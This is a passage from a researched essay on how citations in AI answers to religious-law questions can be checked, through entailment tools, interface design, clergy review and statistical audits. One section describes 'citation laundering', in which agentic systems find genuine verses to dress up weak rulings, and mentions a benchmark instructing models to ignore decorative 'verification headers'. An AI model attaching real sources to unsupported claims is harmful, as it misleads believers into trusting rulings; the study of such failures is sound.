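Even a perfect entailment checker would miss some unsupported citations, because entailment depends only on the two texts being compared, not on whether the cited passage still reflects the law. Canon 1203 of the 1917 Code forbids cremation, so it entails the statement that canon law forbids cremation. A checker that sees only the statement and the canon should approve the citation, and an answer made up entirely of such sentences could score 100% for both recall and precision. The opening of the Mishnah passage on the Shema would also pass if the system quoted only the House of Shammai's rule.

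A strict checker would do better with the example of the glass of wine. Qur'an 4:43 does not state that drinking outside prayer is allowed, so a checker that requires the verse to entail the claim would reject the citation. Such a tool could catch some of the mistakes people make when they read a rule and assume that whatever it doesn't forbid is allowed.

The same strictness causes false alarms. A jurist who permits the anaesthetic argues by analogy or from the purpose of the rule, so neither of the patient's two passages entails the ruling. A checker that requires entailment will therefore flag sound rulings along with bad ones. If it allows looser connections, it has to assess whether an analogy is good, which was already the difficult part of the check.

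Developers could give the checker related texts and their dates. With canon 1176 of the 1983 Code alongside canon 1203, a model would probably detect that the law had changed. Someone would first have to record which texts replaced or limited which others, as citators do for American case law. Fanar-Sadiq's order of authority is not enough alone, because it places the Qur'an above hadith but doesn't show how scholars relate two verses within the Qur'an, such as 4:43 and 5:90. Where the schools disagree, the record would also have to show which school holds which view.

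### Highlights, explanations and warnings

An interface can also help readers judge for themselves. The published experiments so far concern secular questions, and none seems to cover religious citations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This is some of the better evidence in favour of citations, but the benefit probably depends on people being able to understand the sources, which is much easier with an ordinary web page than with a code of religious law.

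Highlighting can mislead readers. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models highlight key facts in the question and the matching facts in the answer. Participants with limited time recognised correct answers faster and more accurately, but when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. The same could happen with the cremation answer, where highlighting the relevant words of canon 1203 would draw the family's attention to a prohibition that no longer applies.

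Warnings tend to make people more cautious without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 participants logic questions and estimation tasks, with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and others got the reasoning without a stated answer. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice but generally failed to improve people's ability to judge when to rely on the model. A notice under every Fanar-Sadiq answer might make the patient doubt sound rulings as well as unsound ones.

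Showing readers arguments for and against a claim may be more promising. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), an older experiment with 80 online workers, compared a model's explanations with passages from a search engine as aids to fact-checking. People who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Seeing both sides reduced this overreliance, although people still did no better than with the search passages.

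For a religious question, the case against could be the rival school's reading or the later text. If the man in Manchester saw the Hanafi argument that the prayer for the Najashi was a special privilege, he would learn something that is not in the report itself. He could not judge which argument is stronger, but he may not need to if he knows which school he follows. Unlike a highlight, which only draws attention to part of the passage, this kind of help gives him information from outside it.

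### Citation laundering

Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) warn about systems they helped to develop, and four of them also worked on Fanar-Sadiq. Their paper, *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, compares ordinary retrieval, which gives a model the five most similar verses once, with an "agentic" method in which the model can search repeatedly, read particular verses and revise its answer.

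The agentic method made the answers more accurate. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 21.9% of the IslamicFaithQA questions correctly by itself. Further training and ordinary retrieval raised this to 38.9%, and the agentic method raised it to 48.9%. The larger Fanar model's score rose from 48.7% to 51.5% with ordinary retrieval and to 57.3% with the agentic method. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 79% of a sample of 200.

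Yet Bhatia and colleagues warn that such tools may enable persuasive "citation laundering". They do not define the phrase, but by analogy with money laundering, it seems to mean making a weak claim look respectable by citing a genuine source. They also list misleading attribution of citations among the new ways the agentic method can fail.

One of their examples shows how this could go unnoticed. Asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, the model with ordinary retrieval confused dawn with sunrise. The agentic version correctly answered that it begins at "true dawn" and cited Qur'an 2:187, the verse in the patient's answer. The grader compared the answer with the expected one and marked it correct. The verse describes when the daily fast begins, so applying it to prayer takes a further step. Jurists do make that connection, but the grader would have given the same mark if they did not.

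Laundering can happen even when the developer is honest. A model that searches for a verse to fit its answer will usually find one, because the Qur'an has more than 6,000 verses and many of them are general. A user could also do it deliberately, by repeatedly asking for evidence for a view they already hold and then sharing the result with its references. Abbas and colleagues list selective quotation and sectarian framing among the risks of Fanar-Sadiq.

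Design can also make a citation look more reliable than it is. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tests whether AI models that read images accept a genuine Qur'anic quotation with the wrong verse number. Some of the images have decorative Islamic borders, and one version of the instructions tells the model not to treat religious-looking design or "verification headers" as evidence. Readers who see a green tick beside a verse need the same advice, since the tick may mean only that the Arabic matches a database.

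A good reply to this warning is that hiding the evidence would be worse. A mufti who receives the patient's answer with its verse, hadith and reasoning can quickly find the weak step. If he received only the words "an injection does not break the fast", he would have to guess how the system reached that answer. Visible evidence also lets scholars, journalists and rival developers expose a system that cites badly, which helps lay users even if they never open a source.

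The reply justifies showing the evidence, but not telling lay users that they can verify the answer with it. References that help a mufti find a mistake can also convince the patient that there is none. Developers could reduce this conflict by stating which checks the software has done. For example, they could replace "verified" with "This quotation matches the Qur'an. No scholar has reviewed the ruling." This is less impressive, but the patient would know what she still needs to ask.

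## Review by clergy before the user acts

Religious traditions have rarely expected lay believers to check a ruling on their own. A person who doesn't know the law usually asks someone who does. Clergy review extends this custom to AI by having a qualified scholar examine each answer before the user acts on it.

### What traditions ask of the lay believer

Muslim jurists use the word *taqlid* for following a qualified scholar's ruling without examining the proofs. Al-Ghazali, a jurist who died in 1111, defended it for lay people partly by arguing that if everyone had to become a jurist, nobody would be left to farm or practise a trade. Supporters also cite Qur'an 16:43, which tells people to ask those who know.

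Manuals for muftis cover whether the questioner may ask for evidence. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist, advised lay people not to demand it. If hearing the argument would put their minds at rest, they could ask on another occasion, or after accepting the ruling. He also recorded a rival opinion that the mufti must give the evidence when it is conclusive, but need not when it depends on reasoning a lay person couldn't follow. A chatbot that attaches a verse to every ruling doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of evidence.

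Other scholars rejected taqlid. Ibn Hazm, who lived in eleventh-century Spain, thought nobody should follow a scholar's mere opinion. He wanted the lay person to ask the mufti whether God and his Messenger had ruled this way, and to go to someone else if the mufti could offer only his own view or that of a school's founder. Many Salafi Muslims today also want to know the verse or hadith behind a ruling, and an AI answer with citations may look to them like the right kind of answer. But Ibn Hazm's questioner still took the mufti's word that the text supported the ruling.

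Asking a scholar also affects who is to blame for a mistake. An article in Prothom Alo about AI and fatwas quotes a hadith in which the sin of a ruling given without knowledge falls on the person who gave it. A patient who asks a qualified mufti has done what Islamic law requires of her even if he is wrong, but she has no such assurance if she follows a chatbot.

Observant Jews take difficult questions to a posek, but not every question. In *AI for Halacha*, an August 2026 column, Rabbi Daniel Mann points out that people have always asked a more knowledgeable acquaintance about clearly established law. A new question, or a dilemma with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities, needs a posek's ruling.

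The Second Vatican Council taught in 1965 that only the Catholic Church's teaching office can give an authentic interpretation of God's word. A Catholic family may read the canon on cremation for themselves, but their interpretation has no authority. Protestants give lay readers more freedom to interpret Scripture. The Westminster Confession of 1646 says that not everything in Scripture is equally plain, but that the unlearned can sufficiently understand whatever is necessary for salvation. This leaves many other questions open, so Presbyterians and Baptists can both accept the principle and still disagree about whether to baptise infants.

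### Is a scholar easier to judge than a citation?

A believer who defers to scholars still has to choose one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree with one of them;
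- what people able to assess expertise think of them, as shown by credentials, for example;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Suppose one mufti tells the dental patient that the anaesthetic breaks her fast, and another tells her that it doesn't. Their arguments are about analogy and the purpose of fasting, so she would have as much trouble judging them as she had judging the citations. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from seeing one expert rebut the other's objections. He recognised, though, that a quick reply may show only verbal skill, and a fluent chatbot would do very well on this test.

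Agreement among clergy is easier for the user to observe, but Goldman warned against relying only on how many experts share a view. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Similarly, agreement among three muftis who learned the same handbook from the same teacher adds little evidence that its ruling is right. It is good evidence of what their school teaches, though, which may be all the user wants to know.

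Track records are a bigger problem. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice can't follow the calculation, but she can see on the day whether the prediction was right. The patient can't check a ruling on her fast this way, because she can't observe whether the fast was valid. Religious law therefore has almost none of the kind of evidence that most justifies trust in astronomers and engineers.

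She can still check the scholar's credentials and possible bias. She can find out whether a recognised fatwa council employs the mufti, where he studied and whether other scholars refer people to him. She can also ask whether a bank pays the scholar who approved its mortgage. Al-Nawawi's manual allowed lay people to rely on similar evidence, a scholar's widespread reputation for being qualified.

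Lay users can judge a scholar more easily than a citation when a trusted institution vouches for him, and they can then rely on that judgement for years of questions. Judging a scholar is much harder online, where anyone can use the title of sheikh and an AI persona can be given it. Even good credentials show only that the mufti is competent in general, not that he is right about the anaesthetic, though he can at least answer a follow-up question.

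### What reviewers see and what they check

Dubai has one of the clearer published procedures. Its director of fatwas, Ahmed Al Haddad, described it to the Emirates News Agency in March 2026, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدعم منظومة الإفتاء الشرعي في دبي*. For frequently asked questions, a closed AI system draws on the department's earlier fatwas and approved books of law. Trained muftis then review the answers or the draft fatwas for scholarly soundness and legal accuracy. They also write new fatwas on matters the department has not covered. Specialist supervisors check the result. A group of muftis studies the hardest questions and debates the evidence.

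The Dubai reviewers have advantages over a mufti who receives a screenshot from a stranger's chatbot. They know which texts the system can search, and they can compare a draft about the patient's injection with the department's earlier ruling to check legal force as well as wording.

The same Dubai department set up an earlier automated programme, "Virtual Ifta", in 2019, according to Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti*. The government dropped it within two years as it turned to more business-oriented uses of AI. Pimentel does not report that it was dropped because of bad rulings.

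In other systems a scholar gets involved later, or only sometimes. Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa authority, announced its platform Haseen in autumn 2026. Users can discuss a question with a closed AI model or send it to Dar Al-Ifta for a documented reply, as Sada El-Balad reported in *باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي.. أمين الفتوى: إطلاق منصة حصين*. Someone who stops after the chat may act on an answer that no scholar has seen. The outlet has ties to the project. It reports that the politician whose foundation helped pay for Haseen also announced a programme about the platform on the outlet's television channel.

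Qatar's Fatwa Chat works on WhatsApp and Telegram and searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas. It refers new and complex issues to human muftis, according to IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026*. An official at the ministry behind the service reported a 99% satisfaction rate, but this is little evidence of accuracy, as is Fanar-Sadiq's high share of likes.

### The old man and the young man

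A reviewer who looks only at the answer and its sources can miss facts about the user that change the ruling. In hadith 2387 of Abu Dawud's collection, the Prophet allowed an old man to have physical contact with his wife while fasting, but forbade it to a young man who asked the same question. The newspaper Prothom Alo describes the contact as a kiss, but the Arabic word covers embracing and similar contact.

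The report gives no reason for the difference. Jurists generally explain it by the risk that a young man would lose control and have sex, which does break the fast. On that reading, the man's age matters only as a clue to his self-control.

Suppose a newly married man of 22 asks an AI system whether he may kiss his wife while fasting. The system answers yes and cites a report from Aisha, the Prophet's wife, that he kissed while fasting. The report is real, appears in Bukhari's collection, and is about this exact act. A mufti who didn't ask who sent the question could confirm all of that and approve the answer. The young man may not know that his age and temperament affect the ruling, in which case he would have no reason to mention them.

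Reviewers therefore need a way to ask users questions. Al Haddad told the Emirates News Agency that the team in Dubai may contact a questioner to clear up something obscure, or to learn which country they live in if the answer depends on local customs or terms. The dental patient's reviewer would want to know what the dentist plans to inject, whether the patient is ill, and perhaps which school she follows. He might also ask whether she could move the appointment to the evening, which would make the legal question unnecessary.

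Software can ask many of these questions too. A system asked about kissing could ask the man's age before answering, and a mufti on the telephone can't see the caller either. The hadith is a strong argument against answering without knowing the person, but a weaker argument that only a human can find out the relevant facts. An experienced mufti may, however, notice an evasive reply or realise that the caller's real problem is something else.

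### Islamic institutions

Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, rules that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. One reason is that the answers may be right, wrong or contradictory, and lack a sound method for deriving rulings. Another is that rulings based on custom change with time, place and person, and jurists reject applying such a ruling after the custom has changed. Better software could weaken the first reason considerably, and the fatwa leaves some room for this by referring to what "current applications" can do.

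In a related ruling from January 2026, Dar Al-Ifta forbade relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Qur'an, as Aaj TV reported in *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). According to iAfrica, Dar Al-Ifta sends readers to recognised commentaries, qualified scholars and trusted institutions instead. The wording appears to allow AI as one aid among others, but a patient who checks her citation only by asking the same chatbot what Qur'an 2:187 means would be doing what the ruling forbids.

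In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, writes that an AI answer may quote a verse or hadith in polished language and still overlook a difference between schools or rest on a bad analogy. He is especially worried about people who act at once on an answer that a marriage is invalid or a divorce has taken effect. He does not want Muslims to avoid AI altogether, and suggests that it can help them word their questions before they see a scholar.

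In November 2026, Turkey's Directorate of Religious Affairs, the Diyanet, hosted a meeting of fatwa councils in Istanbul. It had 100 participants from 52 countries, according to *إسطنبول.. الاجتماع الدولي لمجالس الإفتاء*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026) dates the closing declaration to 24 November. The councils accepted AI applications as research tools but declined to recognise them as fatwa authorities. Their reasons, in the text Yeni Asya printed in *Haktan yana durun*, were that the applications lack a method of legal reasoning, knowledge of context and human responsibility. The councils also called on fatwa institutions to become more visible online and make their rulings easier to reach.

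At the same meeting, the Diyanet's president, Safi Arpaguş, said that information has become easier to get but telling right from wrong remains a serious problem. Sabah's *Dijital kontrolsüzlük dini bilgiyi kirletiyor* (2026) reports that he wanted reliable digital platforms set up and official fatwa councils promoted as trustworthy sources.

These institutions issue fatwas themselves, so they have an interest in the matter, which readers should consider under Goldman's fourth test. Dar Al-Ifta also runs an AI platform, Haseen, which it defends as a way to access what scholars have already decided, with no power to create rulings of its own. That limit distinguishes it from an open chatbot, but choosing an old ruling for a new person also takes judgement. The institutions' interest is a reason to examine their arguments, but it doesn't determine whether the argument about circumstances is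 sound.

### Rabbis for and against

Mann allows AI use only by a Torah scholar who "knows how to check everything before believing anything", and who can use it to find opinions and approaches more quickly. He thinks it is usually highly irresponsible for anyone else to get Torah information this way. His reasons match the errors described earlier, such as invented sources and overlooked majority opinions.

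While writing the column, Mann asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer. For foods on which authorities disagree, the models gave different answers and varied in accuracy. The test was very small, but the pattern suggests that lay users are safest on the questions that, by Mann's account, they could ask a knowledgeable friend.

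Rabbi Michael Abraham defends AI rulings in principle in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, written when ChatGPT was new. He quotes Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who says that only human reason can decide halakhah. Ariel repeats another rabbi's opinion that a Torah scroll checked by a person who erred is preferable to one checked by a computer that did not. Abraham finds this absurd. He argues that today's rabbis have no formal authority and that people follow them because they are probably right, so people could rely on a machine that met the same standard. He proposes testing one on the rabbinic ordination exams and having poskim evaluate its rulings.

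Abraham also answers Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who objects that a posek (a rabbi who rules on Jewish law) should rule differently for different people and that the questioner often needs a relationship with a rabbi. Abraham thinks the expert should explain the lawful options and the drawbacks of each, and the questioner should choose. He adds that people who want human company can go to a rabbi, but that this is no reason to forbid others from using the machine.

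Abraham asks lay people to choose between lawful options, which is easier than verifying a citation because people can often tell which of two options suits their lives. But they still have to trust that the list is complete and correct. His exam would measure general competence, like any credential, and he concedes that it does not test creative thinking. The exam also would not satisfy rabbis who object to AI rulings on principle. Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University holds that Jews should not ask AI for rulings even once it can apply the law properly, partly because it lacks a received tradition and human authority.

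An opinion piece in Israel National News summarises and accepts Wiederblank's case, but argues that rabbis should still help to improve AI answers. Rabbis once resisted putting legal material on the internet because readers might misapply it, but relented when they saw that people would search anyway and find worse sources. If many people already ask chatbots, prohibiting the practice protects only those who obey.

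### How many scholars it would take

Suppose an assistant has 290 conversations a day, roughly twice Ansari's average since its launch, and a scholar spends ten minutes reviewing each. That takes about 48 hours of scholars' time a day. If each scholar can review carefully for six hours a day, the service needs about eight scholars on duty every day.

The ten-minute figure is an assumption. Confirming a familiar ruling might take two minutes, which would cut the total to about ten hours. A divorce question, with messages back and forth, could take an hour. The number of rulings in a conversation also varies, from none to several.

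The table applies the same ten minutes to three real services. On FatwaPro, Dar Al-Ifta's app for Muslims abroad, human muftis answered 1,175 questions in English and 1,300 in French in 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *2475 فتوى بالإنجليزية والفرنسية*. The figure for Dubai comes from Al Bayan's *«إسلامية دبي» تسجل 225 ألف فتوى خلال 2025*.

| Service | Total | Average per day | Scholar-hours per day at ten minutes each |
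|---|---|---|---|
| FatwaPro, 2025 | 2,475 questions | 7 | 1 |
| The assumed assistant | | 290 | 48 |
| Dubai's fatwa service, 2025 | 225,608 fatwas | 618 | 103 |
| Fanar-Sadiq, under a year | 1.9 million accesses | at least 5,200 | at least 867 |

Fanar-Sadiq's total is more than 750 times FatwaPro's. The comparison is rough, because an access may be a request for prayer times or a verse, which doesn't require a mufti. But if only one access in ten asked for a ruling, reviewing them all would take about 87 hours a day over a full year, and the actual daily figure would be higher because the 1.9 million accesses came in less than a year.

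FatwaPro doesn't appear to be growing quickly. iAfrica reports nearly 3,500 fatwas for 2024, more than the 2,475 for 2025, though the two counts may use different definitions.

Dubai's numbers are more encouraging. Al Bayan reported in *«إسلامية دبي» تنجز 92 ألف فتوى في النصف الأول من 2026* that the emirate's muftis gave more than 92,000 fatwas in the first half of 2026, over 86,000 of them by telephone. That is about 475 calls a day. A government that pays enough muftis can therefore handle more questions than the assumed assistant receives. A volunteer project with users in dozens of countries would struggle to find eight qualified scholars for every day of the year, let alone scholars who together know all the schools and languages.

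### Delay, access and privacy

Online questions to the Dubai service take about two and a half days on average, and formal written fatwas take five, according to Al Bayan. Someone considering a mortgage can wait that long, but a patient due for an injection tomorrow morning would probably have it before learning the ruling. Sada El-Balad reports that a Dar Al-Ifta official promoted Haseen on the television channel DMC partly as a way to spare people a wait of a day or two. Users of the chat avoid that wait because the answers they get aren't reviewed.

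A telephone line removes the wait for people who can call one. Others can sometimes take a cautious course until the reply arrives, such as postponing a treatment or planning to make up a day of fasting. But a cautious course isn't always available. For example, a woman who has just read that her husband's angry words ended their marriage has to decide where to sleep that night.

Some people have no scholar to ask. A convert in a small town may live hours from a mosque. FatwaPro's figures cover only two languages. Others have an imam but don't want to tell him, perhaps because they are asking about sex, debt, addiction or loss of faith, and he may know their parents. They might realistically get no answer if a scholar had to review it first.

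Remote review helps with this. Dubai lets only the fatwa team see questioners' details, and people can submit a question without logging in. But anonymity makes it harder to have the conversation that the hadith about the two men calls for. If the young husband leaves no contact details, the mufti can't ask how old he is. Developers could give anonymous users a temporary code so they can return to read and answer the mufti's questions. A chatbot is not automatically more private, since its operator may keep the whole conversation.

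### When clergy disagree or use AI themselves

Two qualified reviewers can give a user opposite answers. Al-Nawawi listed five opinions on what a lay person should do then: take the stricter ruling, take the more lenient one, follow the more learned and pious mufti, ask a third and go with the majority, or choose freely. Under the Babylonian Talmud, someone who has received a prohibition from one sage should not seek permission from another. If two sages are present and disagree, one opinion in the Talmud is to follow the one greater in wisdom and number or, if they are equal, to take the stricter view on biblical law and the more lenient view on rabbinic law.

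Syria's Grand Mufti, Osama al-Rifai, told SANA after the Istanbul meeting that fatwas should not clash from one country to the next. Common positions would make review more predictable, but they might also hide legitimate differences between the schools. A reviewer can more simply name the school whose ruling he has approved, so that the man in Manchester would know whether the approval applies to a Hanafi.

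The reviewer may also be using AI. According to Sada El-Balad, ‘Ayyad told a press conference in August 2025 that AI can help muftis frame a question, analyse its social, economic and legal sides, and collect texts. He reserved the ruling itself for a qualified scholar. In Dubai, the muftis start from an AI draft on common questions, which may influence how they check it. Professional training may not prevent this, since the physicians who followed a faulty AI tool despite its displayed sources were trained too.

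Approval without reading is harder to notice when most drafts are good. If 95 of every 100 drafts are sound, a mufti who approves all of them unread will be right 95% of the time, so his record and his users' complaints would reveal little. Mann warns of the "horrible habit of believing too much", which he also sees among readers of printed anthologies that quote other books. The mufti could write down his own conclusion before opening the draft, at least on questions with serious consequences, but this takes up some of the time the draft was meant to save. Dubai's second check by supervisors also helps, as long as they look at the sources and not only at the first mufti's approval.

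### Referring only the hard cases

Reviewing every answer would take a lot of scholars' time, mainly because most answers need no review. Referral limits scholars' work to questions that the system judges difficult. Haseen refers complicated personal cases, such as those involving family status or inheritance, to a mufti, according to press statements by ‘Ayyad published in Sada El-Balad. Mann's distinction between established law and a real dilemma would divide questions in much the same way.

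The hard categories may account for a large share of questions. Among FatwaPro's questions in 2025, family matters made up 36% to 40%, and inheritance and wills made up 22%. CairoScene's *Family Issues Made Up 40% of Dar Al-Ifta Fatwas* (2026) reports a similar family share in an analysis of more than 45,000 fatwas. If the assumed assistant referred 60% of its 290 conversations, the scholars would still have 29 hours of work a day. The true share is probably lower. Some questions fall under two headings, since FatwaPro's published percentages add up to more than 100. People with complicated problems are also more likely to seek out a mufti, and many family questions are simple.

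Referring questions to scholars by difficulty instead of subject could save more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 58 of the day's 290 conversations (20%) are hard, and that the system refers 90% of the hard ones and, by mistake, 10% of the easy ones. Scholars then receive about 52 hard questions and 23 easy ones, which take about 12.5 hours to review, compared with 48 for all 290. But about six hard questions a day go unreviewed, or more than 2,000 a year.

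Those six will probably look easy. "May I kiss my wife while fasting?" is short and common, and a sound hadith addresses it directly. The funeral prayer for an absent person also seems straightforward to anyone who doesn't know that the schools disagree. A system has to detect the missing fact or the rival opinion to refer the question, and if it could do that reliably, it would have made fewer mistakes in the answer.

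Developers can add cruder signals for referring answers to scholars. They could refer a question whenever several models give different rulings, as Mann's models did on the disputed foods. This would miss cases where all the models repeat the same popular error, since, as Goldman argues, sources that copy one another add no evidence. Developers could also let users request a review of any answer, but the young husband, with a genuine hadith in front of him, would see no need for one. To find the cases these signals miss, scholars would also have to read some of the answers that nobody referred to them.

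## Expert spot-checks of a sample of answers

Scholars can estimate a system's error rate by rating a random sample of its answers, including ones that nobody referred to them. The developer then publishes the rate. The dental patient relies on it instead of judging for herself whether Qur'an 2:187 supports her ruling, much as she relies on a laboratory's accuracy without repeating her own blood test.

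### How an audit would work

The sample has to come from real conversations, and a computer should pick them at random so that nobody can leave out the embarrassing ones. Someone must remove names and other personal details before outsiders read the conversations. Ansari stores messages without identifying metadata, but people may still identify themselves in what they write.

For each citation, the raters record whether the passage exists, whether the answer quotes it correctly and whether it supports the ruling. An assistant with the right books, or a program, can usually settle the first two questions, which leaves the scholars more time to judge whether the passage supports the ruling. They need to see the whole conversation, because an earlier message may contain a fact that changes the ruling.

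At least two scholars should rate each answer without seeing each other's ratings. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes panels of three to five scholars from different schools, regions and specialisms, with a procedure for settling disagreements. If each rating takes ten minutes, two scholars would need about 100 hours in total to rate 299 answers, roughly as long as reviewing two days of the assumed assistant's conversations in full.

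### What 34 answers can show

Ansari's makers have published something close to an expert spot-check. During Ramadan, people rated its answers to 34 questions. Kadous and colleagues report an average score of 4.41 out of 5, references in 82% of the answers and no hallucinations. They call the hallucination result the most important number for their central claim, but describe it as "a sample to extend, not a guarantee".

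Finding no invented content in 34 answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system invents something in a share *p* of its answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 34 is (1 − *p*)^34. That chance is about 50% for a system that invents something in one answer out of 50.

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

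*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/34) ≈ 8.4%

If the true rate were above 8.4%, fewer than 5% of samples of 34 answers would be clean. Only the 28 or so answers with references could contain a fabricated citation, so the limit for citations rises to about 10%.

The table gives the limit for clean samples of other sizes. The last column applies that limit to 290 conversations a day, assuming one answer in each.

| Answers checked, with no errors found | Highest compatible error rate | Bad answers a day at that rate |
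|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10.1% | 29 |
| 34 | 8.4% | 24 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 14 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 3 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* the sample size. When there are no errors, as here, this formula gives a margin of zero, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call "clearly not right". For small samples they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that gives a sensible range even with no errors. For the Ramadan sample, the Wilson interval runs from zero to about 10%. Its upper end is higher than 8.4% because the interval is two-sided.

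A larger audit will usually find some errors. If scholars found six in 300 answers, the observed rate would be 2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. The developer should publish that range along with the 2%.

These calculations assume a random sample, and there is no evidence that the Ramadan questions were chosen randomly. Kadous and colleagues don't explain how they chose the questions, whether the raters were scholars or which version of Ansari gave the answers. If volunteers made the questions up, the 8.4% limit applies at best to questions of that kind. The team did have a random sample of real use in the 10,000 conversations it sorted by topic. Scholars could rate 299 answers from those.

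It is also unclear what the raters counted as a hallucination or whether they looked up the references, so the result can't be used to set an upper limit on the rate of unsupported citations. The average score is hard to interpret too. If each answer got one rating, 29 fives and five ones would average 4.41. That pattern is unlikely, since the raters found every answer helpful, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

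Auditors who count citations instead of answers have to allow for errors that occur together. If a system misunderstands a question, all three citations in its answer may be irrelevant. In the worst case, 300 citations from 100 answers carry no more information than 100 independent citations, and finding no errors would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3% rather than 1%.

### Whether the scholars agree

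When errors are rare, disagreement between raters can be as large as the error rate. Suppose two scholars each flag five of 100 citations as unsupported, but only three of these are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100 citations, but on only three of the seven that either of them flagged. The error rate would be 3% if auditors count only the citations both scholars flagged, or 7% if they count every citation either one flagged.

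Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The two scholars would agree by chance on 90.5% of the citations, because both approve almost everything. Kappa is therefore (96 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An audit should report kappa and the number of citations that only one scholar flagged.

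Published figures on how closely raters agree about answers to Islamic questions are mixed. Atif and colleagues had two people rate a sample of answers in English and another two rate a sample in Arabic, on a three-point scale. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic. By a common convention, values of 0.8 and above are reliable, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 justify only tentative conclusions. These raters compared each answer with a reference answer from an encyclopedia, which is easier than deciding without one whether a hadith supports a ruling.

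An audit should also state what training its raters have. Bhatia and colleagues recruited annotators through an outside company to label the topic and difficulty of questions. All were fluent in Arabic and English and had at least a bachelor's degree. They agreed about 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Those qualifications may be enough for labeling questions, but they don't show that someone can tell whether a verse supports a ruling.

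### Scoring questions on which schools differ

Raters also need a rule for scoring answers to questions on which schools of Islamic law disagree, such as whether the man in Manchester may hold a funeral prayer for his mother in Lahore. Atif and colleagues score each answer against the position of one named school, so answering "yes" to this question can be correct for a Shafi'i but incorrect for a Hanafi.

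A more lenient method is to accept any ruling that a recognised school supports. Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use it in *SAHM* for their benchmark of Arabic questions about finance and Islamic law. They found significant disagreement, such as one school permitting what another forbids, in 14.4% of their 2,000 test questions based on fatwas. The share was 22% for zakat and 8% for *riba* (usury). The answer in Manchester passes by this method, although it may give a Hanafi another school's ruling.

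Auditors could instead judge the answer by its claims. If the answer is that Shafi'is and Hanbalis allow the prayer, the report about the Najashi supports it. If the answer is only "yes", the scholars could mark the citation as "supported in some schools" and publish the share of such citations separately. This would meet Mouhoub's requirement that benchmarks distinguish false answers from valid minority opinions, and would warn users who follow a particular school.

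Without such a category, the result could depend on who sits on the panel. Ansari leans towards Shafi'i positions on IslamicMMLU's test for bias between schools, so a panel of Hanafis might find more errors in its answers than a panel of Shafi'is would.

### Who appoints the experts

A developer who chooses the raters can choose lenient ones. It can also repeat a small audit until the result looks good. If 5% of a system's answers contain errors, a sample of 34 answers has a 17% chance of containing no errors. If the developer runs five such audits, the chance that at least one finds no errors is about 62%. Announcing each audit in advance and publishing every result would prevent this.

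Official fatwa councils have the scholars to do these checks, but many run competing services and some reject AI fatwas on principle, so they might judge answers too strictly or refuse to take part. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to pay for the checks while an outside body draws the sample, appoints scholars from several schools and publishes the results.

Ansari's outside testing so far includes IslamicLegalBench and exams from Dar ul Qasim, an Islamic institute in Chicago. On the exams, it scored 80% in an introduction to the Qur'an and 78% in theology. But the exam questions are not a sample of what users ask, and neither the benchmark nor the exams measure how often its citations are wrong.

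### Splitting the sample

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on difficult questions. Suppose 90% of the questions put to a system are simple requests, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 10% ask for difficult rulings, with an error rate of 20%. The overall rate is 2.9%, but the rate for someone who needs a difficult ruling is nearly seven times that.

Ansari's test scores vary by subject and difficulty. On IslamicMMLU, it correctly answered 99.5% of questions about the Qur'an, 95.8% of those about hadith and 87.2% of those about fiqh. On IslamicLegalBench, it correctly answered 78.4% of the easy questions, 43.6% of the medium ones and 59.4% of the hard ones.

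Language and school of law can affect accuracy just as much. In Atif and colleagues' test of older models, GPT-4o did much worse in Arabic than in English. In English, 56% of its answers for the Hanafi school were fully correct, compared with 37% for the Maliki school. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations don't adequately measure whether Ansari is equally faithful in all its languages.

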